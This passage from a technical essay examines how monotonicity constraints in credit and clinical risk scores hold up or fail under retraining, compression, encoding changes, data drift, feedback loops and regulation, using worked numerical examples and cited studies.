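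An unconstrained model that has the correct direction for a feature can also lose it at the next fit. Logistic regression gave tumour stage a negative weight in 41 of the 50 refits of the bladder cancer model. If a team had released one of the other nine, that model would have passed a direction test for stage, but the next update would probably have failed it. The refits all used resampled data from a single trial. Successive production versions also differ in date, software and encoding, which could cause further reversals.

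### Continuing from the old model

One way to update boosted trees is to keep the old trees and add new ones. If $x'$ is worse than $x$ on a directed feature, every new constrained tree adds zero or more to the difference $f(x') - f(x)$. A monotone model therefore stays monotone, and violations in an unconstrained model can shrink but not grow.

Existing violations may not disappear. In the unclipped version of the lender's tree, a self-employed borrower's value falls from 0.30 to 0.20 when she misses a payment. To correct this, the new trees would have to raise her value after a missed payment by at least 0.10 relative to her value without one, and they will do so only if that improves the fit to the new data. A team that wants to introduce a constraint should therefore refit the model from scratch.

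Another way to retrain is to keep the splits and recalculate the leaf values on new data. XGBoost's *Demo for using process_type with prune and refresh* does this with the "refresh" updater, and LightGBM has a similar function, "refit". This can break the monotonicity guarantee because the midpoint rule works by clipping leaf values. It held the self-employed borrowers with no missed payments at 0.1, although their own data gave 0.30. A refresh that ignored the bounds would restore the 0.30 and the violation, even on the same 400 borrowers.

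Blending old and new values can delay the problem. Suppose each refit keeps 90% of the old leaf value and takes 10% from the new data, and every new batch has the same default rates as the first. Without bounds, the value after $n$ refits is

$$0.30 - 0.20 \times 0.9^n.$$

The value for self-employed borrowers with a missed payment stays at 0.20. The first group's value is 0.194 after six refits, still in the right order, but it rises to 0.204 after the seventh, which reverses the order. A team that tested only the first refit would have missed the violation. Testing the model after each refit is safer than assuming that the library applied the bounds.

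### Compression and distillation

Teams often shrink a model before they deploy it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Rounding never makes a non-negative number negative, so a network with non-negative weights stays monotone. Setting small weights to zero also keeps it monotone, because zero is non-negative.

Networks that limit every slope to $\lambda$ and then add a line of slope $\lambda$ can lose monotonicity more easily. If rounding raises the largest possible slope to $1.02\lambda$, the slope in a directed feature can be as low as $\lambda - 1.02\lambda = -0.02\lambda$.

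If every tree in a model is constrained to be monotone, the model stays monotone when it is compressed by rounding leaf values or removing trees. Rounding all leaf values to the same grid can create ties but never reverses an order, and the trees that remain after removal still have a monotone sum. Both methods can fail if only the sum of the original trees is monotone. Suppose one tree rises from 0.06 to 0.14 at some threshold and another falls from 0.06 to 0.04, so the total rises by 0.06. After rounding to one decimal place, the first tree stays at 0.1 and the second falls from 0.1 to 0, so the total falls by 0.1.

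Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the scores of a larger one, the teacher. The student does not inherit the teacher's monotonicity. Suppose the student $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a monotone teacher $f$ everywhere. If $x'$ is worse than $x$, then

$$g(x) - g(x') \;\le\; \big(f(x)+\varepsilon\big) - \big(f(x')-\varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

If a student model's scores are within one percentage point of a monotone teacher's, a worse case can still score up to two points lower than a better one. Developers usually know the student's error only for a sample of cases, so even this bound is uncertain. A constrained student is monotone even if its teacher is not, so it makes sense to put the constraint on the model that produces the final score.

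### When the inputs change their meaning

A model $f$ receives features encoded from a patient's or borrower's record. If $r$ is the record and $e$ is the code that turns it into features, the score is $f(e(r))$. Sartor and colleagues state that composing two increasing functions gives an increasing function, but composing an increasing function with a decreasing one gives a decreasing function. A proof that $f$ is monotone does not cover $e$, which can change with any release.

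Say a credit bureau replaces a rating on which 1 is the best grade with one on which 1 is the worst. A model whose risk score must rise with the rating now penalises the safest borrowers. Retraining doesn't solve this, because the constraint blocks the splits that would fit the new data. The retrained model will make little use of the rating, but a proof of monotonicity will still succeed. Retraining is enough after a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the order of the values stays the same.

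Many pipelines replace each category with its average outcome in the training data and re-estimate these averages at every retraining. If nurses default slightly less often than drivers one year and slightly more often the next, a constraint on the encoded column first keeps nurses from scoring above otherwise identical drivers, then keeps drivers from scoring above nurses. The consequences are worse when the categories have an established order. In the BOXIT data, recurrence fell as tumour stage rose, so this encoding would reverse the order of the stages. A constraint that risk must rise with the encoded value would then prevent a higher stage from raising the predicted risk.

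Missing values can similarly change position in the feature's order. CatBoost places them below every real value by default. If the next release places them above every real value, or fills them with the median, the model is still monotone, but the constraint compares an applicant who has no payment record with different people.

Adding new features can also undo an old constraint. Suppose a lender adds the number of missed payments per year of credit history as a feature without a monotonicity constraint, and the refitted score adds 0.2 for each missed payment and subtracts 0.6 times this ratio. The score increases with missed payments if the ratio is held fixed, but missing a payment also raises the ratio. For a borrower with two years of history, another missed payment adds 0.2 and subtracts 0.3, so her risk score falls by 0.1. With five years of history, it would rise by 0.08.

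Some commercial software guards against this. According to DataRobot's documentation, *Constraints (monotonic)*, its automated modelling platform marks constrained features in time-series projects as "do not derive" if the user chooses them early enough. DataRobot also warns that some preprocessing steps tend to change the monotone relation between a feature and the prediction, and that predictions may stop being monotone once the platform adds an offset, such as a naive forecast.

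The input may come from a model that someone else retrains. The CERRE policy paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives an invented example of a hospital with four systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its output affects how cautiously the second doses anaesthetic and how readily the third alerts ward staff. The third also feeds the fourth, which helps allocate beds. The first system's vendor then updates it on newer data to improve its accuracy for elderly patients.

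Suppose the update lowers one patient's predicted risk from 12% to 9%, and the hospital's cut-off for high risk is 10%. The unchanged ward system uses looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients, so it will now alert staff later. This can happen even if the update keeps all patients in the same order of risk. If the risk model is not monotone in some feature, such as age, the systems that depend on it may not be either, even if each is monotone in the score it receives.

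### Two monotone models and a birthday

Organisations sometimes fit separate models to different groups. Take a hospital that uses one model for patients under 65 and another for everyone else, to predict the risk of readmission in per cent. With age $a$ in whole years and $k$ chronic conditions, the two models are

$$s_{\text{younger}} = \frac{a}{4} + 6k, \qquad s_{\text{older}} = \frac{a-37}{2} + 5k.$$

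Both rise with age and with the number of conditions, so each would pass any test of monotonicity within its age band. But a patient with two conditions has a predicted risk of $16 + 12 = 28\%$ at age 64 and $14 + 10 = 24\%$ at 65. If the hospital arranges follow-up visits for everyone above 25%, she stops qualifying when she turns 65. Predicted risk falls by $2 + k$ points at the boundary, so the drop is largest for patients with the most conditions.

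The combined score is monotone only if, in addition to both models being monotone,

$$s_{\text{younger}}(64, z) \;\le\; s_{\text{older}}(65, z) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ of the other features.}$$

Neither fitting procedure enforces this condition, because each model is fitted without the other group's data. Even if the condition holds now, refitting either model can break it. The same limitation appears in the DataRobot documentation, which says that a collection of models preserves monotonicity per series or cluster.

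One repair is to give each older patient either the older model's score or the score the younger model would give the same patient at 64, whichever is higher. The resulting score is monotone in both features, but the patient with two conditions then stays at 28% until she is 73, when the older model's score reaches that level. If the older model was well calibrated, the repair overstates her risk for eight years. A single model with a constraint on age that also lets the effect of chronic conditions vary with age would probably be better.

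Recalibrating a model separately for each age group can cause the same problem. Recalibrating by hospital does not violate the constraint if the hospital is an undirected feature, because the constraint applies only between patients at the same hospital.

### A release test

A test for new versions should therefore start from raw records and end at the score that staff actually use. It needs an agreed list of directions, and the reasons matter as much as the directions, since a later team may have to decide whether they still apply. A few entries might look like this:

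| Feature | Direction of risk | Reason | Encoding to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Up | Late payers default more often | A blank does not count as zero |
| Tumour stage, for predicting progression | Up | Published clinical risk systems | Fixed codes in clinical order, not observed rates |
| Body temperature | Up in both derived features | Fever and hypothermia are both dangerous | Degrees above and degrees below the normal range |
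| Credit limit | None | More exposure, but also a sign of the bank's trust | Same currency and unit as before |

To check the encoding, the team can keep a small file of paired records whose order is obvious, such as two applicants who are identical except that one has missed one payment and the other has missed two. It can run these through the current feature code and confirm that the encoded values are in the right order. The file should include blanks, every category and the extremes of each scale. The team should also compare the names of the constrained columns with the list.

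The next step is to test direction on the whole pipeline. The tester makes a raw record worse, lets the code recompute everything that depends on the change, and compares the final scores. This would catch the problem with the missed-payment ratio, which a test on the encoded features would miss. The test should include pairs of original and worsened records that straddle each boundary between models, because random pairs rarely will.

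For constrained trees, proving monotonicity is fast enough to repeat after every retraining. Kumar's tree-by-tree check took 0.6 seconds for 100 trees. If the check fails on a model that should be monotone by construction, someone has probably dropped or misplaced a setting. The pipeline test is still necessary because the proof covers only the model.

The team also has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. If it repeats a random test until the model passes, the pass is almost no evidence that the constraint holds. When 0.1% of pairs are violations, a model passes a test of 1,000 random pairs 37% of the time, and passes at least one of three such tests 75% of the time. The team should therefore add every failing pair to the permanent file and require the next version to score it without a violation.

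For a model meant to be monotone by construction, any violation beyond rounding error should stop the release. For a model trained with a monotonicity penalty, a team might reasonably accept small violations that do not move anyone across a cut-off. The team should not change a direction on the list just to let a version pass. If the evidence about a direction has changed, the team should review that separately. The old version can stay in use in the meantime, though it may be more dangerous than the new one if the population has changed a lot.

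### What the rules ask of an updated model

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually must review a change to a medical device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The device's maker can avoid repeated reviews by getting approval for a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version.

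The FDA's December 2024 text resembles the release test above. It asked manufacturers to identify which processing steps a retraining may change, set acceptance criteria in advance, and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original should help catch gradual changes like the one in the blended leaf values. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

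The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force, because departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law. A manufacturer that wrote a direction test into its plan would therefore have to carry out that test. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports that few AI-enabled devices have a plan, and that 83% of those plans included a protocol for making and testing the changes.

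The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification", so the provider has to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial.

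It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification under the Act. CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly refits its applicant-ranking model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the model's performance between demographic groups. In the hospital example, the update to the first system follows a plan declared in advance, so it would probably not count as substantial, even though it could make the ward system worse. CERRE says this raises the question of how to apply the Act's test when risks come from the interaction of several systems. A provider could more easily argue that a later refit was foreseen if it described its retraining and direction test in the initial assessment.

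In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so whether the duties cover older scores may also depend on how regulators classify retraining.

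In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, and that the timing and extent of later validation depend on how often and how much the model changes. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

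This approach does not require a bank to test the direction of each feature's effect after a refit. The guidance recommends comparing predictions with outcomes, but as the bladder cancer model showed, this can completely miss a feature whose effect has reversed. A direction test fits more naturally under the guidance's advice on conceptual soundness, which mentions interpretability measures. The guidance's advice to consider how models depend on one another would also cover a score that feeds into another score.

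A bank that follows the guidance literally, however, might validate both models and never test the rule that switches between them, because the guidance excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including those two kinds.

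## What happens when the data drift or the score changes them?

A monotonicity constraint built into the model still holds when the mix of cases changes, but it doesn't keep the score accurate or calibrated. A score that passed every release test can still serve its users badly a year later.

In 2026 Yew Lee Tan published two preprints on monotone scores for payment histories, one with simulated borrowers and one with real loans. Together they show how weakly a score's monotonicity guarantee and its accuracy can be related.

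### Four shifts in simulated data

In the simulation study, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, each borrower has 24 successive exposures, which could be monthly balances. In the drift experiment, the chance of default depends on the level of recent exposures and on the peak exposure, and about a quarter of borrowers default. Tan trained each model on 50,000 borrowers, tested it on 10,000 others, and repeated this with five random seeds.

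Two of the models were monotone by construction. One was a recurrent network, which processes the history one month at a time. The other used only the history's sum, mean, maximum, minimum and last value. Tan compared them with two unconstrained recurrent networks, a plain one and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory.

After training, Tan changed the test borrowers' exposures in four ways, each at several strengths:

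- multiplying every exposure by the same number, up to 8;
- stretching the high exposures further;
- adding sudden spikes more often;
- multiplying the exposures of a random share of borrowers by 3 and leaving the rest alone.

| Model | Violations found in all tests | AUROC, original data | AUROC, all exposures × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, recurrent | 0 | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Monotone, five summaries | 0 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
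| Unconstrained, plain recurrent | 51,596 | 0.852 | 0.736 |
| Unconstrained, LSTM | 52,429 | 0.853 | 0.800 |

The zeros follow from a proof, so they mainly confirm that the code is correct. The unconstrained networks each had over 1,000 violations on the original data, and they averaged between two and three times as many under each shift. A monotonicity penalty would probably not have prevented this. In a separate test without a shift, the unconstrained models misordered about 40% of the pairs and penalised networks misordered about 35%, though Tan tried only one penalty weight there.

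Multiplying every exposure by 8 hardly changed the AUROC of the summary-based model. It also multiplies every borrower's sum, mean and maximum by 8, so borrowers keep their order on each summary. A monotone score can still change their order, though. Suppose a score adds a feature $u$ to a feature $v$ that it caps at 10. Borrower A, with $u=3$ and $v=8$, scores 11, and borrower B, with $u=5$ and $v=5$, scores 10. If both features double for both borrowers, A scores 16 and B scores 20. The monotone recurrent network probably lost accuracy because its learned curves similarly flatten above the range of the training data.

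Tripling the exposures of only half the borrowers made all four models rank borrowers much worse. The monotone recurrent network had an AUROC of 0.775, and the other three had between 0.767 and 0.774. For example, a borrower with an exposure of 4 who will repay now appears with 12, and ranks as riskier than one with an exposure of 10 who will default. A monotone score can't correct this, because higher exposures can never lower it. The unconstrained networks could in principle, but they had no way to tell which records were inflated. A lender would face this problem if one of its branches began to report balances in a different currency, and would have to fix it in the code that reads the records.

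Tan describes these as shifts in the inputs, but they also changed the relation between features and outcome, because each borrower's exposures changed while the outcome stayed the same. After multiplication by 8, a recorded exposure of 16 carries the risk that used to go with 2. The experiment therefore resembles inflation or a change of units more than an influx of riskier borrowers. Calibration got worse under all four shifts because the models predicted more defaults from the much higher exposures, while the actual number of defaults stayed the same.

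Constrained boosted trees have a further weakness, because a tree's output is constant beyond its outermost threshold. Tan fitted constrained LightGBM models to two sets of hand-made summaries. When all exposures rose eightfold, 24% and 29% of borrowers got the highest score the model could give, so a lender could no longer rank them by risk. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.790 and 0.784. Monotone neural networks on the same summaries kept an AUROC of up to 0.848.

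The guarantee also held when Tan deleted up to 30% of the exposures and filled the gaps with zeros, the last known value or the mean. But it applies only to comparisons between histories with the same gaps, so if a borrower's worst month goes missing and the software fills in a zero, the score can fall.

### Building a score from a running average and a peak

The monotone recurrent network keeps two numbers for each borrower and updates them every month. With $x_t$ for the exposure in month $t$, they are

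$$e_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + g_1(x_t), \qquad m_t = \max\big(m_{t-1},\; g_2(x_t)\big).$$

The first is a running sum in which old exposures fade at a rate set by $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. The second is the worst exposure so far. The functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ never decrease, and the final score is a function of $e$ and $m$ that never decreases in either. Training determines $\alpha$ and all three functions.

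Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ leave the exposure unchanged, and a borrower's exposures are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The running average goes 0, 4, 3, 1.5, and the high-water mark ends at 4. If the second exposure had been 6, both would have ended higher, at 2 and 6. In general, raising one month's exposure can't lower either number in that month. It can't lower them in later months either, because $\alpha$ is positive and a maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises.

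Some common features of payment histories fail this test. For example, the change in a borrower's balance over the year fails because a higher balance in the first month makes the change smaller. The two numbers also don't capture some patterns compatible with monotonicity. When Tan made the risk depend on the longest unbroken run of high exposures, adding the longest run as an input raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.833.

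### Letting the economy change the memory

A fixed $\alpha$ treats last year's missed payment as equally informative in a boom and in a recession. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, therefore lets the economy change how fast old exposures fade and how much a new one counts. If $z_t$ describes the economy in month $t$, the running average becomes

$$e_t = a(z_t)\, e_{t-1} + c(z_t)\, g(x_t),$$

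where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $c$ is never negative. The economy can also change the level above which an exposure counts at all, and how fast the peak fades.

The functions $a$ and $c$ can have any shape, because $z_t$ does not depend on the borrower. Two borrowers with histories from the same months have the same $a$ and $c$ in each month, so the earlier argument still works. It would fail if a borrower's own exposure reduced the weight on the past. Say the running average is 10, and the model keeps 90% of it after an exposure of 0 but only 50% after an exposure of 1. The new average is 9 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the higher exposure produces a lower average.

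The monotonicity guarantee does not cover comparisons between borrowers assessed in different months. The same payment history can score higher in a recession than in a boom, which, as Tan notes, makes it harder to keep the reasons for a refusal stable.

### From boom to crisis

Tan tested this on loans from Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys American mortgages. The models used each loan's first twelve months to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the following two years. Tan trained them on loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested them on loans made from 2007 to 2009. About 1.3% of the 2004 loans fell that far behind, compared with 9.8% of those made in 2007.

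The baseline was a constrained XGBoost model that used facts about each loan and six hand-made summaries of its payment history. One ingredient of the summaries, a measure of volatility, had no constraint, so the pipeline was not strictly monotone. The baseline's AUROC was 0.885 on a random split and 0.857 on the crisis loans. The table shows how much various additions changed the AUROC.

| Added to the baseline | Change in AUROC, random split | Change in AUROC, crisis loans |
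|---|---|---|
| Learned averages and peaks, no economic data | within ±0.002 | within ±0.002 |
| The same kind of features, conditioned on unemployment and house prices | +0.014 | +0.015 to +0.021 |
| Unemployment and house prices as ordinary columns | +0.017 | −0.002 |
| Learned features conditioned on the calendar date | +0.013 to +0.015 | −0.046 to −0.021 |

How the model received the economic data made little difference on the random split but a large difference in the crisis. Unemployment in the training data ranged only from 4.4% to 5.6%, so trees that split on it had no useful threshold for the 10% unemployment that followed. The conditioned features extrapolated better. The result for the calendar date suggests that the gain came from the economic data and not just from the more flexible model.

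The gain is less secure than it looks in the table. Each figure for the crisis loans comes from averaging five XGBoost models fitted with different random seeds. With single models, Tan got a clear gain in six of ten cases, a clear loss in three and no clear difference in one. The result replicated on loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company, where the gain was 0.006 to 0.013. This replication is better evidence because Tan fixed the analysis before fitting any model to those loans, but it covers the same crisis.

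It's also unclear how much a lender could use the gain. An AUROC over loans from three years includes pairs of loans from different years, and Tan found that the gain came mainly from those pairs. There was no consistent gain among loans made in the same year. A lender that picks the best of today's applicants would therefore benefit little. A lender with a fixed cut-off could benefit more, because the conditioned score can become stricter in a bad year. Recalibration could also make the score stricter, but only after the crisis loans had begun to default.

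Without economic data, the learned features failed a harder test, although they stayed monotone throughout. The lender Home Credit ran a competition that scored models on later weeks that entrants couldn't see, using a measure that penalises rankings that worsen over time. In Tan's own test on late weeks, the learned features raised this measure by 0.22 to 0.30, with large uncertainty. On the hidden weeks, they lowered it from 0.260 to 0.132 on one part of the data and from 0.209 to 0.044 on the other. The fall was about half as large with another random seed.

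### When the true relation reverses

Conditioning on the economy can reduce an exposure's effect in some periods, even to zero, but it can't make the exposure count in the borrower's favour, because $c$ is never negative. If the true relation reverses, no model with a fixed constraint can fit the reversal.

Say a lender requires risk to rise with the number of recent credit applications. At first, 5% of borrowers with few applications default and 15% of those with many. Then a popular comparison website leads careful borrowers to apply widely for the best rate, and the figures become 12% and 6%. If the two groups are of equal size, a score based on this feature alone performs as follows:

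| Score | Predicted risk, few applications | Predicted risk, many applications | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old data | 5% | 15% | 0.64 |
| Old model, new data | 5% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Constrained refit, new data | 9% | 9% | 0.50 |
| Unconstrained refit, new data | 12% | 6% | 0.59 |

The constrained refit is better than keeping the old model, but it discards the feature, much as the boosted trees did when Koklev reversed their constraints. Only the last row fails the monotonicity check, and it is also the only row that describes the new borrowers correctly.

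A constrained model also hides evidence that a feature's relationship with risk has reversed, because the feature's fitted effect goes flat instead of changing direction. A team can look for a reversal by fitting an unconstrained model alongside the constrained one at every retraining and comparing the direction of each feature's effect. If a constraint that never affected the fit before now flattens a feature's effect, someone should find out why before the next release.

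Choosing the directions afresh from each training set would avoid the problem, but it would give up most of the protection. Tan used development data from a panel of American Express customers to set the directions of 15 payment and risk measures. In one development sample, two of the measures were set to lower risk. In another, which left out the customers with the most severe histories, four were. At least two measures therefore changed direction between samples from the same panel. Although each model was provably monotone, an increase in one of those measures could raise predicted risk in one model and lower it in the other.

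Sometimes a relation nearly disappears instead of reversing. American unemployment rose to 14.8% in 2020, yet only 0.68% of the Fannie Mae loans made that year went bad by Tan's definition. The rate was 1.00% for loans made in 2021 and 0.83 to 0.89% for those from 2015 and 2016. The rise in unemployment was brief, house prices rose, and emergency rules let borrowers pause their payments and changed how lenders recorded missed ones. A score that had learned from 2008 how sharply defaults rise with unemployment could have stayed monotone while greatly overestimating the risk. Conditioning on the economy raised the AUROC on these loans by only 0.004 to 0.005, and on Freddie Mac's loans Tan found no gain distinguishable from chance.

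### A score that lowers the risk it predicts

A successful score can produce the same pattern as a true reversal. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, 600 with low severity and a 10% risk of a bad outcome, and 400 with high severity and a 30% risk. It introduces a score that ranks the severe cases first. The hospital then treats those 400, which cuts their risk to 6%, below the low-severity patients' 10%, and reduces the total number of bad outcomes from 180 to 84.

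Now the hospital refits the score on the new data, with severity as the only feature. An unconstrained model learns a risk of 10% for low severity and 6% for high severity, and so treats severity as protective. This is the treatment paradox again, except that here the previous score caused it. A constrained model can't give the severe cases a lower risk, so it pools the two groups:

$$\frac{600 \times 10\% + 400 \times 6\%}{1000} = 8.4\%.$$

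The constraint prevents the reversal, but it doesn't recover the 30%. The new score can no longer tell staff who needs the treatment.

Ordinary validation would be misleading here. On the new data, the AUROC is 0.56 for the unconstrained refit, 0.50 for the constrained refit, and 0.44 for the original score, which prevented 96 bad outcomes. A team that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the original had stopped working and replace it with the unconstrained refit, which is the worst of the three.

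Suppose the hospital can treat 400 patients in each round and the treatment also cuts the risk of low-severity patients from 10% to 2%.

| Score in use | Who gets the treatment | Bad outcomes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 180 |
| Original | All 400 severe cases | 84 |
| Unconstrained refit | 400 of the 600 mild cases | 148 |
| Constrained refit | 400 patients at random, since all scores are equal | 122 |

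The constraint saves about 26 of the 64 patients whom the unconstrained refit would have harmed, but only if the hospital treats a fixed number of patients. If it instead treats everyone with a predicted risk above 9%, the unconstrained refit's reversed score selects all 600 mild cases and leaves 132 bad outcomes. The constrained refit gives everyone a risk of 8.4%, so nobody gets the treatment and there are 180 bad outcomes, 48 more than with the unconstrained refit.

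The damage would also alternate between versions, so a team that checked only every second one could miss it. After a round with the unconstrained refit, the severe cases are untreated and have a 30% risk again, while the mild cases have a 4.7% risk. The next refit therefore ranks severity correctly, the hospital treats the severe cases, and the refit after that reverses the order again. Under the constrained score, the number of bad outcomes also alternates, between 84 and 122.

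Keeping the old data in the training set delays this. If the hospital adds 1,000 treated-era patients in each round to the 1,000 from before the score, the observed risk for severe cases after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{30 + 6n}{n+1}\ \%.$$

It is 18% after one round and 10% after five, the same as for the mild cases. After the sixth round it is 9.4%, which is lower than for the mild cases.

### Loops in clinical models

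Researchers warned about these loops in medicine before they had much evidence of them. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) describes how a model's biases can enter the data that later models learn from. It noted that people had seen this in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the distribution of outcomes in future data, and links this to models that get worse over time. According to *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), updates are essential for handling data shift and policy changes, but they can amplify a model's errors unless someone works to prevent it.

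*MLHOps* (2023), a review of how to run machine learning in hospitals, mentions an increase in false positives as one result. In the severity example, by contrast, the observed risk falls. False positives could increase if a score influences the recorded diagnosis but not the patient's health. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a score flags all of them and 180 others. If doctors record the disease in a quarter of the false alarms, the next model learns from 145 cases instead of 100 and will flag more people. A monotonicity constraint doesn't prevent this. If most of the false alarms are severe cases, the effect of severity becomes too strong, but its direction is still right, so the model satisfies the constraint.

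The largest study is a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. OR Manager (2023) reports that the study, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that October, covered three situations: retraining a model after use, building a new model after another has been in use, and using two models at once. The University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI) writes in its summary, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, that retraining can improve performance at first but then worsen it, because it disrupts the relations the model had learned between a patient's condition and the outcome.

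According to the same summary, one model can spoil the data for another. A sepsis model that works also prevents deaths from sepsis, so if the hospital later builds a model to predict death, the early signs of sepsis will look less dangerous than they are. IHPI adds that nobody knows all the relations between outcomes, so data from any patient whose care was influenced by a model may be unsuitable for training others. A feedback loop can therefore distort a team's training data even if the team never used the score that caused it, and a constraint on the team's own model would again leave a flat effect.

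The size of these effects in a simulation depends on how closely the simulated doctors follow the score and how well the treatment works. The results show that retraining can do harm under plausible conditions, but not how often it has done so in real hospitals.

### Recovering the risk without treatment

To decide whom to treat, the hospital in the example needs the risks without treatment, 10% and 30%. It can try to estimate them by modelling the treatment, keeping comparison data or correcting for the treatment's known effect. Each method depends on different assumptions.

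Modelling the treatment means adding it to the model as a predictor and then computing each patient's risk as if they had not received it. This can't work if the hospital treats every severe case and no mild one, because severity and treatment then coincide and their effects can't be separated. The data must include some untreated severe cases. If 40 of the 400 went untreated and 12 of them had a bad outcome, the model could recover the 30%, though with so few patients the 95% range would run from about 16% to 44%.

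The hospital must also have recorded every reason for treating or not treating that affects the outcome. If doctors mostly left patients untreated when they looked healthier than their records suggest, the untreated group's risk would be misleadingly low, and the model would underestimate the risk for everyone else. The records of treatment, including its timing and dose, must be accurate too.

If the hospital keeps comparison data, it doesn't need to know the doctors' reasons. It could choose 10% of patients at random and give them the care it provided before the score existed. In the example, 40 severe cases per round would miss the treatment, and about ten more of them would have a bad outcome than if they had been treated. That may be unacceptable if the treatment clearly works. The comparison is also invalid if the score influences those patients' care indirectly. For example, doctors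 who have learned from the score that severe cases need treatment may also treat them in the comparison group.

Using records from before the score was introduced requires no new data collection, but it assumes that the patients and the rest of their care have not changed since. A lender has a more basic problem, because it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them to find out, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

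The hospital could also predict the risk without treatment by removing the treatment's effect, as estimated in a clinical trial, from the observed risk. If the trial found that treatment cuts the risk to a fifth of what it would be untreated, an observed risk of 6% implies an untreated risk of 30%. This works even if every severe case gets the treatment, but it assumes that the treatment works as well in the hospital's patients as it did in the trial. If it cuts their risk only to three tenths, their untreated risk is 20%, and the hospital's estimate of 30% is too high by half. The "prediction under interventions" that Van Geloven and colleagues recommend can draw on any of these sources, or combine them.

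A monotonicity constraint suits these methods better than it suits plain retraining. Estimates of untreated risk often come from a small number of patients, so with five or six levels of severity, chance could easily put two neighbouring levels in the wrong order. In that case, pooling them removes noise. In the 8.4% example, however, pooling removed the only information about severity left in the data, which was a relationship in the wrong direction.

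## Does the order of cases survive from one version to the next?

Even if the data don't drift, the score doesn't affect the data it learns from, and every version is monotone, a refit can change which patients a doctor sees first or which applicants a lender refuses. This is because monotonicity fixes only the order of comparable pairs.

### When a refit reverses two cases

The first section compared two loan applicants. A had debts of 45% of her income and no missed payments, while B had debts of 20% and two missed payments. Their score was the debt percentage plus $w$ points per missed payment, and a refit that raised $w$ from 10 to 15 reversed their order without violating monotonicity.

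For a score of this form, any two applicants who differ in missed payments change places at

$$w^* = \frac{\text{debt}_A - \text{debt}_B}{\text{missed}_B - \text{missed}_A}.$$

For A and B, $w^*$ is 12.5. A refit reverses exactly those pairs whose $w^*$ lies between the old weight and the new one. An applicant with debts of 28% and one missed payment has a $w^*$ of 17 with A, which is outside that range, so those two keep their order. In a comparable pair, $w^*$ is zero or negative, so no positive weight can reverse the order. More flexible monotone models can also reverse incomparable pairs, but no single number is enough to predict which ones.

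### Updates that keep every pair in order

A hospital could simply forbid reversals. It would require that if the old version scored one patient below another, the new version must do the same. Assume that no two patients had the same old score, and list them from the lowest to the highest. The new scores must then rise along the same list, so there is a strictly increasing function $g$ with

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = g\big(f_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

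for every patient on it. On these patients the update is therefore no more than a recalibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that AUROC depends only on which scores are higher and which are tied, so it can't change. The hospital could collect ten times as much data and add new features, and its probabilities might get much better, but its ranking would not.

If the old score has ties, a new version can keep the old order and still raise the AUROC. For example, if the old version is a ten-point checklist, the new one can rank patients who had the same number of points. The argument also covers only the patients on the list, so a flexible model could keep last year's patients in order and still rank this year's differently from the old version.

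Recalibration with a strictly increasing function leaves the same people in the top 20%, but it can change who is above a fixed cut-off, such as a predicted risk of 10%.

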